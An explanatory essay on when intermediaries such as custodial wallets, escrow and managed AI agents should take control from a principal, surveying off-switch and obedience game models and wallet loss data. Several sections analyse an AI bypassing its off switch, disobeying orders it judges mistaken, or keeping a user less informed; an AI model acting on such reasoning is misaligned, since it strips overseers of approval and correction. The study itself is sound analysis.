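# When infrastructure should take direct control from a principal to reduce errors

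## What a principal gives up when someone else takes control

People routinely let others hold or operate things that belong to them. Banks keep their money, brokers trade their shares, and AI agents have begun to pay their bills. The *principal* is the person or organisation whose resources are used and on whose behalf others act, and the *intermediary* is the party or program that holds some power the principal has given up. Principals give up this power largely because they make mistakes. They lose passwords, send money to the wrong account and deal with strangers who may cheat them. A competent intermediary can prevent many of these errors, although intermediaries also make mistakes and some of them cheat.

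### One owner, three arrangements

Suppose Ines, a furniture maker, keeps savings in cryptocurrency, wants to buy a second-hand lathe from a seller she has never met, and has an AI agent pay her workshop's bills. She can do all of this with few or no intermediaries.

A cryptocurrency owner's savings sit at an address on a public ledger, and a *private key*, a secret number, authorises transfers from that address. If she keeps the key on her own device, she can move the money at any time without asking anyone. *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023) calls this kind of custody system autonomous because no outsider can block it from sending or receiving. But *Custodial and non-custodial wallets* (Seymour and Goodell, 2024) lists what can go wrong: owners lose the key, break the phone that held the only copy, mistype an address, or give the key to a convincing fake website. The money is then usually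 gone, because nobody can replace the key or reverse a transfer.

A *custodian* is a company that holds an asset, or the key to it, for a customer. In a custodial wallet, such as an account at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, Ines logs in and requests a transfer, and the company signs it. If she forgets her password, the company can let her back in. It can also cap her withdrawals, charge fees or freeze the account. The balance she sees is an entry in the company's books. *Retail Central Bank Digital Currency* (2024) describes ordinary bank deposits in the same way, as claims on the bank rather than things the depositor possesses. A custodial balance works much like a deposit from day to day, though the contract and local law decide who owns the coins if the company fails.

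The lathe poses a different problem. Whoever goes first takes a risk, because Ines may pay and receive nothing, or the seller may ship and never be paid. *Escrow* solves this by having a third party or a program hold her payment until the agreed conditions are met. The idea is old and mostly concerns land. California's Civil Code, which the California Department of Real Estate quotes in its chapter on house sales, describes a grant that a third person holds "to be delivered on the performance of a condition". The state's Financial Code also covers money and "other thing of value", and Public.Law's *Financial Code section 17003* includes a clause for internet escrow companies, the kind Ines would use. Once she has deposited the money, she cannot simply change her mind and take it back, since the seller would not ship if she could.

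*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as systems that "can plan and execute interactions in open-ended environments", such as buying goods online. A *self-hosted agent* runs on the principal's own computer with the principal's own logins. The principal may still depend on a company for the underlying model, but can close the program at any time. A *managed agent* runs on a provider's servers, and the provider holds its credentials, limits and logs. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes one such service. Anthropic supplies the model, the machines and the "harness" (the software that runs the model in a loop and carries out its commands), and it stores the history of each session. Customers can send new instructions mid-task, interrupt the agent, and delete the session afterwards. They can also move some or all of the service onto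 their own machines, so the line between managed and self-hosted is not sharp.

### The four powers

*Direct control* is the ability to act on one's own resources at once, without anyone else's cooperation. It consists of four powers, which an intermediary can take separately. To *act* is to start a use, for instance by sending a payment. To *approve* is to allow or refuse a use that someone else proposes. To *stop* is to halt a use under way, and to *withdraw* is to take the resource back and leave. The typical pattern for the three designs looks like this:

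| | Act | Approve | Stop | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custodial wallet | Removed: the customer requests, the company signs | Reduced: the company can refuse a transfer the customer wants | Left only until the company signs, if it allows cancellation | Delayed by limits and reviews, or blocked by a freeze |
| Escrow | Removed for the deposited sum | Left, but used once, when the buyer accepts the conditions | Removed, unless the conditions provide for it | Delayed until the conditions fail |
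| Managed agent | Left: the user can still pay a bill herself | Left, waived or partly passed to the provider, depending on settings | Left, but only through the provider's servers | Left, with a delay before the system drops a deleted credential |

The wallet row is more complicated than it looks, because a principal who gives up the power to act can, in a well-designed system, gain some power to stop. With her own key, Ines has little power to stop a transfer, since she cannot recall it once the network has recorded it. A custodian that waited an hour before signing large transfers would give her a chance to cancel them.

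The losses are subtler with managed agents. The user keeps nearly every power in some form, but how fast it works and whose cooperation it needs change. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's machine, and according to Anthropic, if the user changes a permission rule while the agent is working, the change applies from the agent's next tool call. In the managed service, according to Anthropic's *Permission policies*, a running session keeps the tool settings it started with, and changes apply only to later sessions. The user can still interrupt a running session but can't tighten its tool settings.

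Withdrawing access has a similar lag. Ines can store her logins for outside services in what Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* calls a vault, and she can replace or delete them at any time. However, running sessions pick up the change only when the platform next checks the stored credentials, which it does periodically. If she is in a hurry, she can cancel the login at the bank or shop that issued it, which the agent's provider doesn't control.

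Approval is the power that varies most. The same permission system has three settings. One lets the agent's tools run without asking. Another pauses the session until a person approves, however long that takes. Under the third, named "auto", the provider's server judges each call and runs it, refuses it or passes it to the user, and the user's software cannot override a refusal. A customer who chooses "auto" therefore gives the provider a veto and gives up reviewing the calls the server considers safe. No set of tools uses "auto" unless the customer turns it on, but the built-in tools run without asking by default.

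Payment products vary in the same way. ChatGPT Wallet, which lets OpenAI's agents buy things, requires a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) describes the check: the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. With a wallet from the Indian payments company Cashfree, now in an invite-only trial, the user decides in advance by setting an amount, a number of payments and an expiry date. The assistant then pays electricity or broadband bills within those limits. A spending limit does not check the invoice, as Makhana Mornings' *Cashfree’s AI bill payments* (2026) notes, so an inflated electricity bill that fits under the cap still goes through.

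Companies expect principals to move along this scale. In *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026), Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, says that most purchases will at first still need a person's approval. He suggested that after a thousand approvals the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) goes further and argues that approval of each purchase should not last, since an agent that needs it is only a faster checkout button. That seems right about convenience. But it also means that a table like the one above describes a product only on the day of purchase, because the principal may later give up the approvals listed in the "approve" column with one tap.

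### Holding an asset and being able to use it

An actor that holds a digital asset often doesn't control it, and so may have access to the asset without being able to use it. Seymour and Geoff Goodell, a computer scientist who studies digital payments, use definitions that separate the two. An actor has *possession* of an asset if that actor alone "can effect changes to the asset", and *control* if that actor alone has "the means to specify legitimate changes to the asset".

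Either the owner or someone else can hold an asset, and either can control it, which gives four cases. In the first, the owner does both, using a hardware or software wallet that nobody else controls. In the second, the owner holds the asset but someone else controls it, as when a device's built-in security chip enforces the rules of an issuer or a public authority and blocks any payment that breaks them. In the third, an online service holds the asset and conducts the transactions, as with an ordinary custodial wallet. In the fourth, the service stores the asset, but the owner remains responsible for every transaction.

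Different people can hold possession and control because a digital transfer needs both a valid authorisation, usually a signature made with the private key, and someone in a position to put the change into effect. *A Scalable Architecture for Electronic Payments* (Goodell, Toliver and Nakib, 2021) requires digital cash to let an owner hand an asset to a custodian for safekeeping without enabling the custodian to spend it. The custodian can still shut others out, "including the legitimate owner", temporarily or permanently, because possession includes that ability. A party with possession alone can therefore block Ines but not spend her money, while a party that also has control can do both. Of the four powers, she loses the power to act if she hands over control, and someone else can block her power to withdraw if she hands over possession. She has direct control only if she keeps both.

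Managed agents have a similar split, in that an agent can use a login it can't read. When Ines stores a login as an environment variable in Anthropic's vault, the agent works with a placeholder, and the platform swaps in the real secret only as the request leaves for the outside service. This protects her from an agent that leaks secrets, but not from one that logs in properly and pays the wrong bill.

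English law defines control differently from Goodell. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, treats control as the closest functional equivalent of possession for digital assets that fit neither of the traditional classes of property, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains. A summary by the law firm A&O Shearman says the Commission's notion of control covers both the ability to exclude or permit access and the ability to use the asset. Goodell would call the ability to exclude "possession". The legal concept serves to identify who has the asset, and one term is enough for that when the same person has both abilities, but separate terms are better when a custodian can block transactions and only the owner can sign them.

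Most existing cryptocurrency systems do not offer that choice conveniently. *Condition-Triggered Cryptographic Asset Control via Dormant Authorization Paths* (2026) says that current designs equate control with permanent possession of a private key, which cannot express inheritance, supervision or conditional delegation. People who need those things turn to custodians, outside contracts or programs on the ledger, each of which adds something new that can fail.

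### What counts as reliable, and where losses come from

*Reliability* here means how rarely a system produces outcomes the principal would reject, with worse outcomes counting more. Both stolen and blocked payments count as errors. If the custodian freezes Ines's account on the day her rent is due, that is an error even though none of her coins are missing.

The expected yearly loss from one kind of fault is *f* × *s* × *n*, where *f* is how often it happens in a year, *s* is how much each affected person loses, and *n* is how many people a single fault affects. The total expected loss is the sum over all kinds of fault. Suppose 10,000 people each keep $1,000 under their own keys, and each year one in a hundred loses the key. The 100 faults cost $1,000 each, or $100,000 a year. If all 10,000 people move to one custodian with a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of losing everything, the expected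 loss is 0.01 × $1,000 × 10,000, which is also $100,000, and each customer's own risk is unchanged.

The two situations still differ greatly in how the losses fall. Lost keys are a steady 100 or so a year, so an insurer that collected a little over $10 from everyone could pay every claim. The custodian loses nothing in most years and $10 million in a bad one, and by then the company that should compensate the customers has collapsed. This is a *correlated failure*, one fault that harms many principals at once, and an average doesn't show it. Centralisation also has an advantage, since a custodian that repairs one weakness repairs it for ten thousand people, whereas nobody can make ten thousand people back up their keys.

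It also matters who caused the loss. Some losses come from the principal's own mistakes, such as the lost keys and mistyped addresses above. Others come from the intermediary's mistakes, such as weak security that lets a thief in or a model that misreads an instruction. Still others come from disloyalty, when the intermediary understands what the principal wants but serves someone else, usually itself. Goodell (2022), in *Tokens and Distributed Ledgers in Digital Payment Systems*, sees this danger in any account that another party runs, because the power relationship leaves room for "paternalistic or abusive behaviour". A court-ordered freeze fits none of these categories, because the custodian is obeying a third party with power over both the custodian and the principal.

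Wagman gives an example of a bad purchase whose cause is hard to identify. A user asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000, and it books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment was authorised, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. The receipt would look the same whether the user's instruction was vague, the model misread a clear one, or the platform ranked that hotel first because the hotel paid it to, a conflict of interest the user cannot see. Wagman notes that OpenAI takes no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, but that could change.

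Mistakes and disloyalty, though, need different remedies. Better engineering reduces an intermediary's mistakes but does little about disloyalty, because a disloyal intermediary that becomes more capable can favour its own interests more skilfully. Disloyalty also doesn't average out over many transactions, because it always favours the intermediary.

Giving up control lowers total loss for Ines, or anyone in her position, when the intermediary prevents more loss from her own mistakes than it adds through its mistakes and disloyalty. Only the mistakes it actually prevents count, since a customer with a custodial wallet can still give her password to a fake website. While Ines held the key, she could respond to bad service by moving her money. If the custodian can delay or refuse that, she needs some other way to learn what it has done, contest it and recover her loss.

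## When overruling a principal reduces error: the formal models

Suppose Ines's agent finds an invoice that looks slightly wrong. It could pay, refuse, or ask her. AI researchers and economists have built small mathematical models of this choice. The models omit nearly everything about real wallets and agents, but they give exact conditions under which an intermediary with no goals except the principal's should ask, obey, or overrule her.

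### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models two players, a human and a robot, where the robot can stand for any AI system. The robot is considering one action, whose value to the human, *U*, may be positive or negative. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has no goals of its own, and its payoff is the human's payoff.

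The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, and both players get *U*. It can switch itself off, and both get 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human, who either lets it go ahead (both get *U*) or switches the robot off (both get 0). The human decides before the action begins, so waiting preserves her power to approve more than her power to stop, despite the game's name.

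Let *p(U)* be the chance that the human lets an action of value *U* proceed, and let E stand for the expected value, the average over everything the robot considers possible. Waiting is worth E[*p(U)U*]. If the robot doesn't wait, it picks the better of acting and switching off, which is worth max(E[*U*], 0). The robot's incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = E[*p(U)U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

A rational human lets every good action through and blocks every bad one, so Δ can't be negative. Waiting for the human avoids the bad actions if the robot would otherwise have acted, and gains the good ones if it would otherwise have switched off. Δ is the smaller of these two gains, and it is above zero whenever the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad result, even if it is 99% sure its action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result in decision theory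 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

The result depends on the human's choice carrying information about *U*. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The car is nearly certain that it should drive safely to the school, and the toddler's pressing the button would reveal almost nothing about whether the driving had gone wrong. The argument rests on the toddler's limited reasoning, so it wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

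Most principals fall somewhere between a toddler and a perfect judge. For a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake, and a robot whose estimate of *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

Δ = σ² E[*p′(U)*] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Here *p′(U)* is how steeply the human's approvals rise as the action gets better, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what her judgement adds, and the second is the loss her overrides would cause if they were unrelated to the action's value. The robot should therefore ask her if it is unsure and she is discerning, but not if it is confident and she is erratic.

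Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. If a designer makes it permanently unsure so that it always asks, it defers more but accomplishes less, and the loss grows with the number of options it has to choose from.

### The error rate at which asking stops paying

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the bell-curve assumption and calculates the value of waiting for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, so an example needs only two possible outcomes. Suppose Ines's agent finds a discounted batch of oak. Buying it is worth +10 to her if the wood is dry (probability 0.7) and −20 if it is damp (probability 0.3). If the agent asks her, Ines inspects the offer and misjudges it with probability *e*, whether the wood is dry or damp.

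Buying without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the agent asks, Ines approves a good offer with probability 1 − *e*, which adds 7(1 − *e*), and mistakenly approves a bad one with probability *e*, which subtracts 6*e*, for a total of 7 − 13*e*. Asking is better as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 46%, so the agent should ask Ines even if her judgment is only a little better than chance.

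The limit moves a great deal with the agent's confidence and with the stakes:

| Chance the offer is good | Loss if it is bad | Value of acting alone | Value of asking | Asking wins while *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 20 | 1 | 7 − 13*e* | 46% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 9.5% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 4.5 | 9.5 − 14.5*e* | 34% |

In the second row, an agent that is right 95% of the time should overrule anyone who errs in more than about one case in ten. In the third row, a bad outcome is equally likely but five times worse, so asking is again worthwhile for most people. A provider that decides when to ask based on confidence alone, ignoring the size of the possible loss, will therefore skip some of the approvals that matter most.

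The kind of mistake Ines makes also matters. If she approves everything, she never blocks a good offer but never catches a bad one, so asking her is worth the same as acting alone. If she never blocks a good offer and catches half of the bad ones, asking is worth 4 in the first row, compared with 1 for acting alone.

The example so far assumes that interrupting Ines does no harm. In the second row, asking her adds only 1 even if she judges perfectly, so if the interruption does more than 1 worth of harm, the agent should buy without asking. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* that a system with no uncertainty about the human's preferences never gains by deferring to an imperfect human. If asking does any harm, such a system doesn't defer even to a rational human.

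Their robot has to learn the human's preferences from her choices between pairs of options. In 1,000 simulations they gave it 30 such choices, with some noise in them, and compared four ways of estimating her preferences. The robot never deferred when it kept only the single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would. It sometimes deferred under the other three methods, which also tracked how wrong the estimate might be, and the results of those three differed little. Whether a system defers therefore depends partly on its estimation method, which its user would never see.

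### Replacing an order with something better

In the off-switch game, the human can only allow or block what the robot proposes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) consider a robot that receives orders and may do something else instead, so its choice affects the principal's power to act. They want a car to yield to its owner when she takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident.

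In each round of the model, the human orders one of several actions, and the robot carries out either that action or a different one. Every action has features, such as price or speed, and its value to the human is a weighted sum of those features. The human knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from her orders, some of which are mistakes.

The *autonomy advantage* is the expected value of what the robot does minus the expected value of what the human ordered. This difference is zero whenever the robot obeys, so the advantage can be positive only if the robot sometimes disobeys. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is rational. If the human is not rational, a robot with the right model can do better than it would by always following her orders.

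A robot can serve someone better than she serves herself, even though she knows the weights and it doesn't, because it sees many of her orders and random mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose Ines nearly always picks the cheapest supplier who delivers within a week, but late one Friday orders the same screws at double the price. Her past orders are better evidence of what she wants than this one. The more erratic the human, the larger the robot's advantage eventually becomes, though the robot also takes longer to reach it because each order is weaker evidence of what she wants.

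All of this assumes that the robot's model includes everything the human cares about. Milli and colleagues used simulations with ten possible actions to test what happens when the model has the wrong features. When the model lacked some of the relevant features, the robot disobeyed more than it should have, and its advantage over a blindly obedient robot could turn negative. When the model had irrelevant extra features, the robot obeyed more than one with the correct model and still did better than a blindly obedient one.

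The asymmetry makes sense given how a robot interprets a surprising order. Suppose Ines orders her timber from a dealer who charges more than his rivals but gave her credit in a bad year. A robot that models only price and delivery time can't represent loyalty, so it can explain the order only as an error, and corrects it. A robot that models more features has more ways to explain an odd-looking order as what she wants.

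Milli and colleagues also suggest a test. The robot obeys the first ten orders while checking how often its model would have had it follow a human's first order. If the model would often have refused, it is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. The test relies on a fairly simple method of inferring the weights, which picks those that best fit the orders. This method also keeps the robot's actions the same even if its designer has misjudged how error-prone the human is, whereas the theoretically optimal robot's actions can change. In the long run, Milli and colleagues recommend aiming for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but until then they advise designers to "err on the side of obedience".

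### When the system sees what the principal can't

In both models, the human has all the facts she needs and errs only through bad judgement. In practice, she often sees less than the system does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that in this case a system can gain by bypassing its off switch, even when the human is perfectly rational and the two have identical interests.

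Their example is an assistant that helps a user delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that works on one version only, either "legacy" code for 1.0 or "modern" code for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which kind it is. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it gives 0:

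| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A user with version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5, an average of −1, so she refuses. A user with version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or +5, an average of +2, so she agrees. Since each version is equally likely, always asking is worth 1 on average.

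Suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, as before. The four payoffs are +3, −1, 0 and +5, which average 7/4. This is the best the pair can do without talking to each other. The assistant runs legacy code because it can do little harm, but leaves the decision about modern code, which can crash the computer, to the user, who knows the version.

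If one side knows everything relevant that the other side sees, it can safely make every decision, even when neither sees the whole situation. Garber and colleagues show that giving the user more information can lead the assistant to consult her less, using a variant with three operating system versions. When the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant asks every time, and the average payoff is 1. When she can see the full number, the best plan has the assistant run one type of code without asking, and the average rises to 4/3. She knows that the assistant asks only about the other type, so when it asks, she can infer which type of code she has, and the full version number lets her use that information to decide.

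Few users reason this way about a pop-up. Garber and colleagues also model a user who ignores what the question implies, and find that giving her more information can make the outcome worse. A system that maximises the shared payoff could then have a reason to keep her less informed. It is hard to see how that serves her, and Garber and colleagues caution that a payoff function may not capture everything a person wants. Ines, for example, may simply want to know what is happening to her own computer.

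It would be simpler for the assistant to tell her which kind of code it has. She would then approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, which beats 7/4. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a system able to pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. Partial messages don't guarantee this and may even make deferring less attractive. This is a reason for a payment agent to include the unusual line of the invoice in the approval request before concluding that the user isn't informed enough to decide.

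### Authority and attention

The game models take the human's judgement as fixed, but economists who study delegation point out that how much people know depends on how much their decisions count.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model a boss and a subordinate each put effort into investigating possible projects, and each either learns everything about them or nothing. When the boss is informed, she picks her favourite. When she isn't, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because overruling him blindly would probably be worse. If she is informed one time in ten and he is informed eight times in ten, she makes 10% of the decisions and he effectively makes 72%, although she has the formal right to make all of them. (The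 rest of the time neither knows enough, and nothing happens.)

Like the boss, a user who approves an agent's purchases without reading them has formal authority but leaves real authority to the agent. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. An "approve" button is therefore little evidence that the user has real authority.

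In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss may still want to give a subordinate the formal right to decide, because he has more reason to investigate if she can't overrule him. However, he will then choose what suits him. Software doesn't need this incentive to investigate, but the people working with it may need it.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to an employer who must give the final say to either an employee or an AI. The AI finds the employer's best option with probability *A*, at no extra cost, while the employee must work to learn anything. If the AI has the final say, the employee's knowledge matters only when the AI has found nothing, so he is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". With the paper's simplest cost of effort, his chance of being informed is 1 − *A* if the AI decides and 1 − *kA* if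 he decides, where *k* is how good the AI's choice is for him relative to his own favourite. For *A* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.5, that chance is 20% if the AI decides and 60% if he does.

This loss of effort can outweigh what the AI contributes. If the employee's favourite option is worth 90% as much to the employer as the best one, an AI with the final say must find the best option about 89% of the time for the employer to do better than with no AI. Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may sometimes prefer a less reliable AI to keep people alert.

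In this model, though, the person who loses authority is an employee with interests of his own, whereas Ines is the principal. If the AI aims at exactly what she wants, *k* equals 1, and both formulas put her chance of being informed at 1 − *A*, whoever has the final say. She pays less attention because the AI is good, and keeping the formal right to decide doesn't prevent that.

The experimental evidence on this effect is mixed. Harvard describes a study in which Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI tools of different quality. Recruiters with the lower-quality AI were less likely to "fall asleep" and tended not to pick the recommended candidate automatically. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had online participants judge whether statements were true or false, with or without an AI's estimate. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident,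 but this had only a small effect on the quality of their judgements. Overconfidence was a bigger problem. Participants gave their own impressions too much weight, so when the AI was confident, they were less accurate than if they had followed it.

The best design in that experiment let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest, along with the AI's estimate. This is roughly the rule that follows from the off-switch game. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They found that the best design would still send some cases to people, though far fewer, and would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. In this task, every mistake counts the same and the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking. Neither is true of Ines's purchases, so the result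 supports automating routine checks more than automating her choices.

### What has to be true of the principal and the intermediary

Any case for overruling a principal depends on three assumptions: she errs often enough, the intermediary's model of her interests is right, and the intermediary pursues those interests.

How often users err can partly be measured, and researchers have counted some of wallet users' mistakes. But error rates differ between people and from day to day, while a company usually writes one rule for all its customers. If that rule suits the average user, the company will overrule some customers who know better.

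The intermediary can't easily notice when the second assumption fails. Suppose, in the oak example, that Ines errs 20% of the time and the offer has a 0.7 chance of being good, but the agent puts that chance at 0.95. It values acting alone at 8.5 and asking at 7.4, so it buys without asking. In fact, acting alone is worth 1 and asking is worth 4.4, so the agent loses her 3.4 on average each time, while its estimates show a gain. If she objects, an overconfident agent will count the objection as another of her mistakes.

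*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two common sources of such errors in AI agents. First, nobody can specify an objective completely, so an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" closes them unresolved. Second, an agent reads things its principal never sees, such as a seller's web page, and may act on information the principal would have rejected. Agents can also defer too much. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that sycophancy, the tendency to please whoever is asking, may make an agent reluctant to challenge a bad request. Such an agent loses the autonomy advantage when disobeying would have helped.

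The third assumption is that the intermediary gains only when the principal does. Suppose it cares about Ines's result but also earns a commission on each completed purchase, and that she errs 30% of the time. Ines gains 3.1 if the intermediary asks her and 1 if it acts alone. But she would approve only 58% of offers, so the intermediary loses 42% of its commissions by asking. Once the commission exceeds 5, it does better by acting alone, even though it weighs her gains and losses equally with its own.

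A company can have such a conflict even without a commission. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models a contractor who chooses which AI model to use and how much computation to spend on a task. The client sees only the quality of the result, while the contractor pays for the computation and receives only a share of the value, so the contractor's best choice may not be best for the client. The company's interests still matter when an AI system is added. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) treats the AI as having no interests of its own and carrying out a specification written by the wealth manager, whose incentives may differ from the client's.

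A real company is therefore most likely to break the third assumption, because its revenue or costs usually depend on what the customer does. An AI system is most likely to break the second, because it has to infer what a person wants from a short instruction and a limited history. A managed agent can break both at once. It may misread what Ines wants, and it may also follow a rule about when to ask her that its provider wrote to increase sales. The games also assume that the system correctly calculates when to defer, and experiments are needed to find out whether trained models accept shutdown at all.

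## Custodial wallets and the losses they prevent and cause

In the models above, a principal's error rate is known. For cryptocurrency, researchers have tried to measure it, and they can also add up what custodians lose. Losses from principals' errors look very different from custodians' losses, and the easiest way to see why is to follow one payment through each system.

### One transfer, made twice

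Suppose Ines owes a timber merchant 0.1 bitcoin and keeps her key on a hardware wallet, a small device that signs transfers without revealing the key to her computer. She pastes the merchant's address into her wallet software and types the amount. The device shows both on its own screen and signs the transfer when she presses a button. The software sends the signed transfer to the computers that run the Bitcoin network. They check that the signature is valid and the coins are unspent, and one of them adds the transfer to the public ledger.

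On this route, either the software or Ines can catch a mistake. A bitcoin address includes a checksum, a few characters calculated from the rest, so the software rejects nearly every mistyped address. Ines may also notice an error on the device's screen. But a valid address that belongs to the wrong person passes the checksum, and few people compare long addresses character by character. Some malware exploits this by replacing a copied address with the thief's. After Ines signs, her wallet may have a few minutes to replace the transfer with another that pays a higher fee. Once the transfer is recorded in the ledger, it is final. Hardly anyone can block her transfer, because if one computer leaves it out of the ledger, another can add it.

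With a custodian, the same payment goes through more steps. Companies differ in the details, but a typical sequence is:

| Step | Mistake it can catch | How it can block an honest customer |
|---|---|---|
| Login | A thief has her password but not her phone | She loses the phone and can't prove who she is |
| Request | The address isn't on her saved list | A daily limit, or a waiting period for new addresses |
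| Internal ledger | The payment exceeds her balance | The company has put a hold on her funds |
| Risk checks | The payment is unlike her usual ones, or goes to an address linked to theft | A false alarm, or a court order |
| Pooled keys | None | The online wallet has too few coins |
| Signing | The request exceeds the signing system's limits | The company has suspended signing |
| Broadcast | None | The network is congested |

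If the merchant has an account with the same company, the company can make the payment on its internal ledger by lowering one balance and raising the other. No coins move, and the company can reverse the entry if Ines picked the wrong merchant. Otherwise it has to send real coins, which it usually pools across customers instead of keeping hers at a separate address. It typically keeps most of the pool in *cold storage*, where the keys stay offline. The rest is in *hot wallets*, which are connected to the internet and used for daily withdrawals.

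A signing service, the program that uses the pool's keys, has no information about Ines. It signs requests that appear to come from the company's own systems and relies on those systems to have checked them. A thief who can send it requests directly therefore bypasses most of the checks in the table.

### Errors removed and errors added

The custodian almost eliminates the risk of a customer losing her key, because it holds the key for her. If Ines forgets her password, she can recover her account, but a thief who takes over her email or phone number can request the same recovery. The custodian also prevents or reverses some payments to wrong addresses, mainly through saved address lists and reversible internal payments. It catches some fraud too, but it can miss a scam in which a caller persuades a customer to move her savings to a "safe account", because she logs in correctly and confirms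 everything herself.

Risk checks also block honest payments. Suppose one withdrawal request in 1,000 is a theft, and the check stops 90% of thefts but 1% of honest payments too. Out of 100,000 requests, it stops 90 thefts and 999 honest payments, or about 11 honest payments for each theft. The check is worthwhile if honest customers can get their payments released by phone the same afternoon, but it may not be if the company freezes their accounts for a month and doesn't answer their calls.

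Custodial wallets also expose customers to losses that a person with her own key doesn't face in the same form. Thieves can steal the pooled coins. The company can become insolvent, sometimes because it has lent or spent its customers' coins. The failures of FTX and Celsius in 2022 left customers waiting on bankruptcy proceedings. The company can also freeze an account on its own initiative or on a government's orders. It can lose keys too, as the American custodian Prime Trust did when it lost access to some of its wallets.

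### What the loss figures can and can't show

Evidence on how often owners lose keys is limited. *The Other Side of the Coin* (Krombholz, Judmayer and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 990 Bitcoin users, and 22.5% said they had lost bitcoin or keys at least once. About 43% of those blamed themselves, for example for wiping a hard drive or mislaying a device. Others reported hardware failures, software failures or security breaches.

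This is a lifetime figure, and converting it to a yearly rate requires guessing how long respondents had used Bitcoin. It implies that about 12% had a first loss each year if the typical respondent had used Bitcoin for two years, or about 5% if for five years. The respondents were volunteers and early users, many of whom had owned bitcoin when it was nearly worthless and had little reason to look after it. People who lost everything and gave up on Bitcoin were probably less likely to answer.

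Estimates of total lost bitcoin are weaker still. In 2017 Chainalysis, a company that traces transfers on public ledgers, estimated that between 2.78 and 3.79 million coins were lost, or 17% to 23% of all bitcoin then in existence. Such estimates depend heavily on how long coins have sat unmoved, because the ledger doesn't record whether anyone still has the key. An estimate based on age alone would count coins as lost even if their owner was simply holding them. In July 2025 the financial company Galaxy Digital announced that it had sold more than 80,000 bitcoin for an early Bitcoin investor whose coins hadn't moved for about 14 years.

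Theft is easier to count because stolen coins move. In its review of 2025, Chainalysis reported about 158,000 thefts from personal wallets, with at least 80,000 victims and $713 million lost, or an average of at most $8,900 per victim. Losses from services were far more concentrated. The three largest hacks, including the theft from the exchange Bybit, made up 69% of those losses.

The number of victims and the size of thefts are not enough to show whether personal wallets or services are dangerous. A comparison also needs the number of accounts and the value held in each group. If 8 million people kept their own keys, 80,000 victims would be 1% of them in a year, but if 80 million did, they would be 0.1%. Similarly, a loss of $713 million is 0.7% of $100 billion but 0.07% of $1 trillion.

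Even with those numbers, the comparison would be incomplete. Thefts from services include attacks on trading programs that run on a ledger, which aren't custodial wallets. The figures omit lost keys, frozen accounts and ordinary insolvency. They measure what thieves took, which may be more than customers lost if a service repaid them. People who keep their own keys may also be more skilled than people who use a service, or richer and so more attractive to thieves. Ines therefore couldn't predict what would happen if she switched, even from a perfect comparison of rates.

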